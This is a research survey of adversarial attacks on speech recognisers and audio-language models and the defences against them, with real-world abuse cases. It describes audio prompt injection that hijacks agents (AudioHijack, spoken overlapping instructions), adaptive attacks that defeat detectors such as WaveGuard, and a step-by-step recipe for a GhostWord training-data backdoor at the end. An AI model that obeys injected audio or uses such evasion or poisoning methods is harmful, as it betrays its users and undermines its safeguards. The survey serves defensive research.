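The researchers defined the tools themselves, so the tests involved no user's calendar or mailbox. In a statement to IEEE Spectrum that Futurism quotes, Microsoft said the study examined "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", and that the company offers developers tools for adding further protection to their applications. Its description of the tests is accurate, but Microsoft leaves the protection to whoever builds the application. Mistral did not answer the magazine's request for comment. Chen and colleagues had reported the attack to both companies.

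### Defences against AudioHijack

When the researchers gave Voxtral-Mini a written warning about injected instructions, with examples, the attack's success rate dropped by less than seven percentage points for every behaviour except refusals and phishing links. Infobae says that defences reduce the attack's effectiveness by barely 7%, but in the paper this figure applies only to this defence on this model.

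Three other defences were also weak. When the model checked its own answer against the user's request, it detected only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers. It almost never detected false refusals, which look like ordinary answers. Another detector hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the output changed. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, it got 21% to 36% of cases wrong. WaveGuard, a detector designed for speech recognisers, was hardly better than guessing.

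For the last defence, the researchers trained a simple classifier to compare the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request, because AudioHijack draws attention to the recording. The classifier caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If the test set held equal numbers of altered and harmless recordings, these figures imply that it flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service that processes a million harmless recordings would raise some 19,000 false alarms.

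Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack designed to reduce the model's attention to the recording. The classifier then caught only 69% of the altered recordings, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. One practical advantage of the classifier is that a service's operator can read the model's attention weights.

### SoundBreak

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had the simpler aim of making a model answer wrongly. They altered only the soundtrack of videos to attack models that combine sound, video and text. Their main target was VideoLLAMA2, an open model that answers questions about videos. A single ten-second perturbation, repeated for the length of the soundtrack, had to work on every video.

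Of the six loss functions tested, the most effective made the audio encoder's output for the altered sound as different as possible from its output for the original. It turned 89% of VideoLLAMA2's correct answers into wrong ones on a set of multiple-choice questions. Using all six together raised this to 96%, cutting the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%.

The 96% holds only for questions like those the researchers had trained on. On questions about musical performances, the same perturbation changed 14% of the correct answers. On a third set, where the model describes a video in its own words, the rate was 59%. That figure is hard to interpret because four of the losses changed fewer than a fifth of the multiple-choice answers but still scored 42% to 50% on the descriptions. Some of these changes may reflect natural variation in the descriptions or in the verdicts of the language model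 that judged them.

The perturbations were also strong. The one behind the 96% result had about four times the power of the original soundtrack, although the abstract refers to low perceptual distortion. Among perturbations weaker than the soundtrack, the most effective changed 56% of the answers, and its power was only slightly below the soundtrack's. By comparison, AudioHijack's changes to speech had less than a hundredth of the recording's power. Hussain and colleagues did no listening test, but people would almost certainly notice sounds this strong.

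The researchers report that the attack transfers poorly between models, but they measured this with a loss that changed only 10% of answers on VideoLLAMA2 itself. It changed about 4% and 5% on two versions of Qwen Omni. These results are weak evidence of how well the stronger perturbations would transfer.

Some perturbations transferred much more strongly to Whisper. The one that changed only 10% of VideoLLAMA2's answers raised Whisper's word error rate by 97 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the perturbation had 14 times the power of the original sound. The encoder-based perturbation raised the rate by 96 points, the combined one by 49 and the other four by 4 to 10.

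Hussain and colleagues conclude that Whisper responds mainly to the size of the distortion. Their results fit this only loosely. The combined perturbation distorted the sound more than the encoder-based one but did about half as much damage. Another distorted it almost as much as the encoder-based one and added only ten points. The encoder-based perturbation therefore seems to disturb something that Whisper also relies on. These perturbations only caused Whisper to make mistakes, and none made it write words chosen by an attacker.

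### Instructions in ordinary speech

An attacker doesn't need a model's weights to give it spoken instructions. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested 11 agents with 2,160 generated recordings in which a malicious spoken instruction overlaps with the user's speech. The researchers processed the added speech to make the agents more likely to understand and follow it. Google's gemini-3-pro-preview, whose weights are secret, followed the malicious instructions 69.10% of the time on average. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records the agent's tool requests.

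The researchers also built a defence that separates the overlapping voices and checks whether they are consistent. It lowered the attack's success rate more than warnings in the prompt did, but gave more false alarms when many people were talking.

Spoken instructions were much less successful in *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of defences for language models. The study used a synthetic voice to read aloud text containing hidden malicious instructions, and gave the model the recording instead of the text. The attacks' success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on OpenAI's GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus.

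The likely reason for the contrast is that the legitimate instructions in this test were typed, so the model could treat text as requests and sound as content. A model can't use that distinction when the user also speaks, as in *Piggybacking on Perception*. However, the two studies used different models and instructions, and neither tested this explanation.

### Files and loudspeakers

The tests of AudioHijack and SoundBreak used audio files. A real attack through an uploaded recording, or on an agent that fetches sound from the web, would also arrive as a file. Futurism's article opens with a different case, in which a video playing in the background takes over a smart speaker. Chen and colleagues did not test this and list real devices as future work. A real room would add its own echoes to the artificial ones, and the perturbation might no longer work.

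Two other methods, the music-based commands in *Hearing Without Noticing* and near-ultrasound, have reached such models through the air, and both deliver something close to the spoken command. Hussain and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sadasivan and colleagues, *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, as evidence that perturbations computed from a model's gradients can survive background noise and echo.

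## Defences for speech recognisers

A perturbation that makes a speech recogniser transcribe a particular sentence is fragile. Carlini and Wagner found that noise too weak to disrupt the recognition of ordinary speech destroyed their hidden phrases, and the simplest defences exploit this fragility. Other defences remove sounds that people can't hear, train the recogniser on attacks, or check that a person spoke the command. Many defences stopped the attacks they were first tested on, so adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a specific defence, are a better test.

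### Changing the sound to see whether the transcript changes

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes the detector that hardly beat guessing against AudioHijack. The detector did much better on speech recognisers, for which it was designed. It transcribes each recording twice, once as it arrives and once after a change to the sound, and flags the recording if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold.

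In one test recording, someone says "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about". DeepSpeech transcribed the original correctly, even after the detector lowered the sampling rate, rounded the samples or filtered the sound. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the transcript to "browse to evil dot com". Filtering the attacked recording changed it again, to "srown to withe cot gom", which differs from the attack's 22-character transcript by ten character edits, a rate of 0.45. Rounding the samples instead recovered almost all of the original sentence.

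The researchers tried five changes. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding each sample to one of 64 levels, and weakening very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compressed description. One reduces the sound to a Mel spectrogram without phase information and estimates a new waveform from that. The other, linear predictive coding, describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it. The program keeps the weights, which capture the shape of the vocal tract, and replaces everything else with random noise.

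On 100 recordings from Common Voice, the detector classified 95% to 100% of cases correctly when the attack forced a chosen phrase, depending on the attack and the change. Its accuracy was only 83% to 92% against the universal perturbation of Neekhara and colleagues, which garbles the original sentence instead of replacing it, so the two transcripts differ less.

Hussain and colleagues report very high detection rates with no false alarms for two of the three targeted attacks. But they tested about 100 ordinary recordings, so a detector that wrongly flags 3% of such recordings could still have produced no false alarms by luck. The defence doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary recordings, because the user receives the transcript of the unaltered recording. It requires a second transcription, which can run in parallel, and up to 0.78 seconds to alter the recording, compared with the 2.54 seconds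 DeepSpeech needed per recording on the same processor.

An adaptive attacker needs a perturbation that produces the target phrase both before and after the change, which only takes another term in the loss:

loss = c · ‖δ‖² + CTC-loss(x + δ, t) + CTC-loss(g(x + δ), t)

Here g is the change and t is the target phrase. The researchers ran this attack on their own detector, with full knowledge of the detector. An accuracy of 50% in the table is no better than guessing.

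| Change to the sound | Perturbation relative to the recording | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no detector) | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 50% |
| Rounding | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | −29.4 dB | 86% |
| Mel spectrogram | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | −16.7 dB | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram, louder attack | −15.1 dB | 50% |

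The three simple changes are therefore useless against an attacker who knows about them. The other two force the attacker to make the perturbation about 30 dB louder than on an undefended recogniser. Hussain and colleagues conclude that people would hear it, but they infer this from the decibel figures, and their attack did not use auditory masking. Qin and colleagues had shown that masking can make a louder perturbation less noticeable, so an attack that used it might be harder to hear.

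An earlier test shows how much such results depend on the attacker's skill. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, also attacked defences that make simple changes to the audio, and succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. But their perturbations against rounding reached about −10 dB, which is easy to hear. Hussain and colleagues needed only −36.7 dB, even though they rounded more coarsely and had to produce the target phrase twice.

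### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that does not alter the audio. It transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. A recogniser uses neighbouring sounds to identify each word, and an attack tunes the perturbation for the whole recording, so the first half alone may not produce the corresponding part of the target phrase.

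The recogniser transcribed one ordinary recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". It transcribed an altered version of the recording as "this is an adversarial example", but the first half of that version as "thes on adequate".

The researchers measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random altered recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, with 50 recordings from each. These figures don't give the rate of false alarms, which depends on the threshold for flagging a recording.

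Yang and colleagues then tried to beat the detector by optimising the half and the whole together. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on how they compared the transcripts, but only if the attacker knew where the detector would cut. If the attacker prepared for a cut at one half and the detector cut at two thirds, the AUC stayed between 0.88 and 0.97. They therefore recommended a random cut and concluded that the method resists adaptive attacks.

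*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned that conclusion by retesting the detector with an attack that included several possible cuts in its loss. According to Hussain and colleagues, this attack fooled the detector every time and added very little noise, whereas Yang and colleagues' own attacks had been too weak.

### Making attacks audible

*Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) aims to stop attackers from hiding commands from people nearby, which would take away an attack's main advantage. It does not try to prevent attacks altogether, because an attacker who can change a recording without limit can replace it with a clearly spoken "unlock the front door". A recogniser that refused this command would also have to refuse it from its owner.

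Dompteur gives the recogniser only what a person can hear. It removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which speech hardly needs. It also calculates the masking threshold at each moment and frequency, and deletes any sound that is not at least a margin, Φ, above it. If the threshold is 40 dB and Φ is 6 dB, Dompteur deletes a sound at 44 dB and keeps one at 50 dB. The researchers then trained Kaldi from scratch on the filtered speech, so that it would learn not to depend on the missing parts.

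Filtering modestly reduced accuracy on ordinary speech. Unmodified Kaldi got 5.90% of the words wrong, compared with 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14 dB. Limiting the frequencies alone lowered the error rate to 5.55%.

The adaptive attacker knew everything about the system and fed it altered files directly. In each of 50 speech recordings, the attacker tried to hide the same phrase, "send secret financial report". A negative figure in the last column means the perturbation was stronger than the recording.

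| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Recording relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues say that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of noise on average, which is the difference between the second row and the fifth. This figure comes from the only two attacks that succeeded at Φ = 12 dB. There is stronger evidence for the broader result that, with a larger margin, fewer attacks succeeded and those that did were louder. When the attacker used music and Φ was 0, all 50 attacks succeeded, with quieter perturbations than unmasked attacks on ordinary Kaldi needed.

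In a listening test with 355 people, recordings altered to attack Dompteur sounded clearly worse than both the originals and the masked attacks on Kaldi. However, the listeners could compare each recording with the original, which a victim could not do. Yuan and colleagues also found that people who notice noise may not suspect an attack. Dompteur therefore protects least against attackers who already accept audible noise, as most attackers of commercial assistants do.

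### Training on attacks and cleaning the input

Adversarial training works for speech as it does for images, but the developer has to generate new attacks and retrain each model separately. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) explains that purification instead cleans each input before it reaches the recogniser, which stays unchanged.

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AudioPure, which cleans sound with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise back into realistic recordings step by step. AudioPure first adds a little random noise, which masks the perturbation's fine pattern. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and ideally the perturbation with it, because it reconstructs speech like that in its training data.

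Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on single-word commands and report that it withstood diverse attacks. A later system, WavePurifier, extended the idea to longer speech. It is difficult to decide how much to clean the audio, because too little cleaning leaves the perturbation in place and too much damages the sound that the model needs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes this problem for fake-speech detectors.

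### How well the defences protect Whisper

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares four forms of adversarial training and four input-processing defences on Whisper's small model. The table gives the word error rates for English speech under the most informative of these defences. WaveGuard is used here to clean the audio rather than to detect attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training, four kinds | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
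|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM, a gradient attack built for transfer | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Silencing sound (Raina and colleagues) | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Changed speech features | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

The defences worsened results on ordinary English speech by one or two percentage points and almost completely stopped the silencing sound from working. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* also suggests a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, as a possible defence against attacks that suppress Whisper's output.

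However, the attacks in the table were not adaptive. The researchers computed all of them on an undefended Whisper model and then tested the recordings on the defended ones. An adversarially trained Whisper is a different model, and a silencing sound rarely works on a model it wasn't designed for. The drop from 99.5% to about 6% may therefore reflect poor transfer more than real resistance. An attacker who knew about a low-pass filter could also restrict the sound to the frequencies it lets through.

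The last row is worse for the defender. This attack, too, was designed without knowledge of the defences, yet even WaveGuard, the best defence against it, left more than half of the words wrong. The attack changes the speech itself, so there is no separate layer of noise for a defence to remove. All these attacks only spoil the transcript, so the results don't show how hard it would be to make a defended Whisper output a chosen sentence.

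Purification may reduce accuracy much more in other languages. AudioPure raised the character error rate for ordinary Chinese speech from 6.29% to 27.67%. But the same comparison gives a rate of only 5.96% for Chinese recordings that contain the silencing sound. An attack should not improve the transcript, so at least one of these figures needs checking.

### Detecting a loudspeaker

Checking whether a sound came from a person or a loudspeaker can work regardless of the perturbation. An attacker in a room usually needs a loudspeaker, and *Sok* notes that its circuits add distortions that a human voice lacks. Void, a detector that compares how live and replayed speech spread power across frequencies, had error rates of 0.3% on one set of recordings and 11.6% on another, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). The gap suggests that its accuracy depends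 heavily on the equipment and rooms. Void also caught every inaudible command in results cited by *GhostTalk* (2022).

Other detectors check for signs of a living speaker. Some detect the pop of breath on the microphone, as *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) describes. VoiceLive uses a phone's two microphones. People form different speech sounds in different parts of the mouth and throat, so the difference in arrival time between the microphones changes from sound to sound. The phone compares these changes with a stored pattern for the user. *A Continuous Liveness Detection System for Text-independent Speaker Verification* (2021) reports an accuracy above 99% and an equal error rate as low as 1%, at which the system rejects 1% of live speech and accepts 1% of replays.

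VoiceGesture makes the device emit ultrasound and analyses how the speaker's movements change it, as *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) explains. *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* (2021) reports an equal error rate of about 1% for it on both phones and smart speakers. At that rate, it would wrongly reject someone who speaks 20 commands a day about once every five days.

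Attackers can adapt to these checks too. If they know which distortions a detector measures, they can try to compensate for them before playing the sound. They can also avoid the loudspeaker by injecting commands through a power line, as GhostTalk does. "Sok" points out that commands spoken by a real person pass the usual checks, whatever led the person to say them. The checks also don't help a service that transcribes uploaded files, because much of the legitimate audio it receives is recorded.

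A detector trained to recognise hidden voice commands, such as the one by Carlini and colleagues, is itself a classifier. An attacker who has a copy can therefore, in principle, add a term for it to the loss and search for a command that fools both the speech recogniser and the detector.

### Confirming and limiting commands

A product can also limit what an attacker gains by fooling the recogniser. Checking the owner's voice adds little protection if the device checks only the activation phrase, as the phones and tablets in Sugawara and colleagues' tests did. A second device is harder to fool. WearID uses a smartwatch, which the owner has to be wearing, to confirm that the command came from an authorised user. "Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications" reports that, in tests with two watches and 1,000 commands, WearID recognised users' commands with 99.8% accuracy and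 fraudulent ones, audible or inaudible, with 97.2% accuracy.

An assistant can instead ask the speaker to complete a small task, much like a CAPTCHA, such as repeating random digits. A recording prepared in advance can't contain the right answer, but a program that recognises the question and answers in a cloned voice might still pass. The owner also has to spend time on every check.

For purchases, a spoken "yes" is weak confirmation because the attacker can play that too. A tap on the owner's phone is stronger because the attacker would also need to control the phone. Even a simple question can help if the owner is present. Confirmation questions from Voxtral-Mini before it sent an email stopped many of AudioHijack's attempts.

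Designers can also limit what a voice command alone can do. An assistant could play music for anyone but require a key or a phone to open a door. The Ford in Sugawara and colleagues' tests had such a limit, since nobody could drive it away using only a voice command. These limits hold even if an adaptive attack defeats every detector in the recogniser. They don't help when the transcript itself is the target, for instance when someone wants moderation software to miss speech in a video.

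## Attackers, motives and cases outside the laboratory

Every defence has drawbacks, such as more transcription errors or an extra tap on a phone. Whether one is worth using depends on who is likely to attack and how. The table compares the likely attackers of each kind of system.

| | Ad blocker | Copyright detector | Voice assistant | Audio-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | A publisher or ad company that gets its ads shown | An uploader who uses someone else's work | Someone who wants a door opened, a purchase made or publicity | Someone who wants a user's data or a false answer |
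| Knowledge | The whole blocker, which anyone can download | At most the service's decisions | Usually only the assistant's responses | Everything for open models, only the answers for others |
| Control | The page or the ad, rarely both | The whole file | The sound at its source, but not the room | The recording, but not the user's request |
| File or sensor | File | File | Microphone | File in most tests |
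| Retries | Unlimited, in private | Possible, but visible to the service | Unlimited on the attacker's own device, few near the victim | Unlimited on an open model |
| Cost of failure | An ad goes unseen | Usually a claim on the video, sometimes a penalty for the channel | The owner notices | The user may notice a strange answer |

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a publisher can't tell in advance which visitors use an ad blocker, so it has to send the altered page to everyone. They assume that publishers and ad networks obey the advertising rules and avoid harming readers. They don't assume this of individual advertisers, some of whom have spread malware through ad networks, or of people who post on social media. Attacks that turn a blocker against its users, for example by hiding other people's posts, are therefore more likely to come from advertisers or social media users than from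 publishers.

An uploader can't inspect Content ID but can upload one altered version after another, as Smitelli did. The penalty for getting caught is often light. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim affects the video but usually not the channel or account. The greater risk is that the rights holder requests the video's removal, which can lead to a copyright strike against the channel.

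An attacker can buy the same model of voice assistant as the victim's and practise at home. The attacker may get only one or two chances near the victim, because an unprompted response from the assistant would alert the owner. The attacker also has to bring a loudspeaker or laser close enough to the device, or get the victim to play the sound.

### Do attackers need imperceptible changes?

Most research on defences assumes that the attacker receives some input, such as a photograph, and may add only a perturbation with a small norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty papers with this assumption and argued that it rarely matches what limits an attacker in practice. They describe five degrees of freedom:

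- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker has to start from a given input, and nobody may be able to tell the altered version from the original.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker has to start from a given input but may change it visibly, as long as it keeps its content.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may use any input that seems genuine to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may use any input that carries a certain content, such as a spam email that contains its advertisement.
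- **Unconstrained input:** anything goes.

One example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past a copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate an odd border or a cropped picture, so the pirate's changes only have to preserve the content. Pirates already make changes like these, for instance by filming a television screen.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider an advertisement or voicemail that contains a hidden command to a voice assistant. The sound has to seem harmless only if someone is listening and the assistant carries out the command without answering aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the spoken answer has little reason to disguise the command.

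"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change to the input that people couldn't perceive, and didn't find a convincing one. A less noticeable attack can still be useful, because it is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who can't find an imperceptible change can use a larger one or start from a different input. Often an even easier attack doesn't involve the classifier at all. Some papers, for example, imagine an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, although it would be easier to knock the sign over.

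Defences against small perturbations may not protect against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Mądry's team had trained to withstand small ℓ∞ changes to handwritten digits. When they heavily altered only the background around each digit, the network got every image wrong, even though the digits remained easy to read. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle could also cause an error. Finding such a line typically took six tries and required no knowledge of the network.

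Tramèr and colleagues reply that ad blocking is a perfect example of the threat model that Gilmer and colleagues call unrealistic. The publisher or ad company has access to the blocker's model. It has to get a particular ad past the blocker and can't keep trying new ads until one gets through, and readers shouldn't notice the attack.

The first two points are convincing, but the third doesn't require an indistinguishable change, since readers never see the original page. Small perturbations are convenient for a publisher because they can't annoy anyone, but a patterned border around the ad would work just as well if readers didn't mind it. The attack therefore counts as content-preserving on Gilmer and colleagues' scale.

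The reply also applies only to blockers that judge ads by their appearance. Publishers have countered ordinary blockers with methods that don't require computing a gradient, such as Facebook's scrambled label, CNAME cloaking and planted fake ads.

### Attackers who guess

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, moved the argument from what attackers need to what they do. The team, which included researchers from universities and companies such as Meta, looked for adversarial examples in two places.

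The first was the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. None gave evidence of an attack that used gradients.

The second was a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise logos. In July 2022 it examined hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was unsure about them. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The makers of these pages mostly used simple tricks. On 25 pages they changed the style of the company's name, on 23 they blurred the logo, and on 20 they cropped it or other parts of the page.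 Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain whether real attackers compute gradients, since a finished page doesn't show whether its maker guessed or computed. In the slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The study's sample is also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A good perturbation would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so that page would never have reached the analysts. The study shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes effective, but it could easily have missed the most successful gradient-based attacks.

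The economic argument is stronger. An attacker chooses the cheapest method that works. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that computing the perturbation is not the expensive part. It costs more to build a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark. A publisher that used one transparent mask on all its pages would also leave a common mark, which the blocker's developers could collect and train their classifier to ignore.

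Companies also make their systems hard to probe. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's protection against spam. The first checks whether a program is acting instead of a person, the second whether the account is genuine, the third whether its behaviour looks normal, and the last what the post contains. The first layer will probably block someone who sends thousands of slightly different pictures to find a classifier's weak point. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

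A 2021 contest gave some idea of the labour involved. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages got past seven secret detectors but still looked the same. Four teams fully succeeded. The winning team of two made only 320 queries but took 42 days. The third-placed team, a single person, made 608 queries and took 12 days. An attack that makes few queries can therefore still take weeks of expert work, although papers on attacks against commercial speech services often present a low query count as proof of efficiency.

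Published success rates may also be too high. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examined attacks on commercial image classifiers, for which earlier studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It found that the attacks work less well than those studies suggest, and attributed the difference to several common mistakes in the experiments. The paper did not cover audio, but most tests on speech services use a similar set-up.

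### The advert that woke Google's speakers

The best-known attack on voice assistants outside research used ordinary speech. On 12 April 2017, Burger King aired a US television advert in which an actor said, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home* reports that phones and smart speakers around the country then read out the burger's ingredients.

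Google stopped this within hours. According to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017), Google Home no longer reacted to the advert but still answered when a person in the room asked the same question. Google must have had a way to recognise that particular recording. It may have used a fingerprint, as copyright detectors do, which would block a known sound but not a new one.

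The recogniser transcribed the question correctly, and nobody had altered any sound to mislead it. The assistant wrongly treated a voice on television as its owner's. Burger King also had no reason to hide the command. *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* (Roberts, 2017) describes the affair as probably a bid for free publicity, and an inaudible command would have earned none.

The company would have lost little if it had failed. Roberts concludes that nothing in the law seemed to prevent such adverts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had already asked the US Federal Trade Commission to examine whether always-listening devices broke the laws on wiretapping or unfair marketing, but the commission had declined to investigate.

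### Setting off Content ID on purpose

In the summer of 2021, a sheriff's sergeant in Alameda County, California, tried to use copyright detectors against people who were filming him. While talking to activists outside an Oakland courthouse, he took out his phone and played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space". According to VICE News, he told them they could record all they wanted, but added, "I just know it can't be posted on YouTube."

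The activists posted the video anyway, and the sheriff's office began an investigation. The video soon had about 300,000 views on YouTube and almost 800,000 on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Cop tried to use a Taylor Swift song to keep protestor video*. Lumen Database's *The Weaponization of Copyright by Police Officers* (2021) calls the incident one of the more recent examples of a wider trend among police officers.

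The sergeant didn't need to know how the detector works. Fingerprints like Shazam's can identify a song through other noise, so any copyrighted hit would do. He hoped that a correct match would get the video taken down. But matches rarely lead to removal, because most rights holders leave the video up and take its advertising income. That may be one reason the recording remained on YouTube.

Other people have attacked the library of reference files instead of altering uploads. A detector treats whoever supplied a reference file as the owner of the work, so someone who registers another person's song as their own can collect the income from every video that contains it. This requires no perturbation, because the uploads already match the reference file.

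In 2021 the US Department of Justice indicted two men for such a scheme. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, they were accused of posing as representatives of rights holders and taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue. This case involved by far the most money of any documented.

One bad reference file can produce thousands of automatic claims, even when no fraud is involved. A record company may register a track that contains public-domain material or a passage it doesn't own exclusively, and anyone else who uses that material then risks a claim. YouTube has a team that checks reference files for accuracy, and the company limits access to Content ID partly to prevent such errors and abuse.

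### Two and a half billion claims a year

YouTube's figures give an idea of how often these systems act. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* takes the following numbers from the company's latest transparency report:

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368, up 14% from 2024 |
| Rights holders with access | 7,626, of whom 4,454 made claims |
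| Share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
| Claims that the rights holder chose to earn money from | over 90% |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608, or 0.51% |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 67.42% |
| Appeals that uploaders won after a rejected dispute | 75% |
| Disputes that went through every stage | 10,698, of which fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit |

The total is far above the 950 million claims a year that Bechtold and colleagues mention. Their number may cover only half a year, since YouTube reported 772 million claims for the first half of 2021 and over a billion for the second half of 2023.

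Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims, but this share is not Content ID's error rate. Some of the claims they defeated may have been correct, because a dispute ends in the uploader's favour if the claimant withdraws the claim or doesn't respond in time, according to YouTube's report for late 2023. But many uploaders with a good case probably never dispute a claim, because they don't know how or fear making things worse.

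YouTube published figures for the first half of 2021 and, according to EFF, concluded that its copyright system must be working because rights holders make many claims and video makers keep uploading. EFF objected that angry video makers can't leave in protest because they have no comparable site to go to.

Fraud seems more common where access is open. Anyone can ask YouTube to remove a video through a public web form, and in 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of these requests were probably based on a false claim of ownership. This rate of attempted abuse was over ten times the rate for YouTube's other copyright tools combined.

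The figures don't measure evasion, because a song that gets past the detector produces no claim for YouTube to count. Judging by the figures, the likely penalty for most uploaders is that the advertising income goes to someone else, and an uploader who only wants people to hear the music loses nothing by that. This may be why few uploaders would go to the trouble of computing a perturbation.

### Has anyone used gradients outside research?

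No one outside research is known to have used a perturbation computed from gradients against an ad blocker, a copyright detector or a speech recogniser. Researchers made the altered songs that got past AudioTag and YouTube. Burger King, the sergeant and the men accused of fraud all used unaltered speech or music.

The situation looks similar in other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects intruders in computer networks, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues' statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. The paper predicts that attackers will make simple, blind changes, without having the model or querying it.

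The lack of cases is only moderate evidence that no such attacks have taken place. The search of the incident database was brief and is now four years old. More importantly, successful evasion is hard to notice. A perturbed ad that gets past a blocker looks like any other ad the blocker missed, and users have no reason to examine its pixels. False triggers are easier to discover, because people may complain when their speaker talks unprompted or their video disappears. All the events described above were false triggers or false claims, which may reflect what people notice as much as what attackers do.

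### Poisoned training data

Nearly all the attacks on speech models so far alter the input to a finished model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead alters some of the model's training data. The model then works normally unless an input contains a certain trigger, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose.

Earlier backdoors for speech recognisers added a sound to many training recordings and replaced each transcript with the same sentence. A developer can find these by counting how often each transcript occurs. Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026), in *GhostWord*, made the change much harder to spot by altering a single word at a time:

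1. Create a trigger, a burst of noise about 0.4 seconds long, and pair it with a target word such as "allowed".
2. Pick a word at random in a training recording and use forced alignment to find the moment when the speaker says it.
3. Add the trigger quietly over that word, and replace only that word in the transcript with "allowed".
4. Repeat this for a small part of the training data, with other triggers for other target words.

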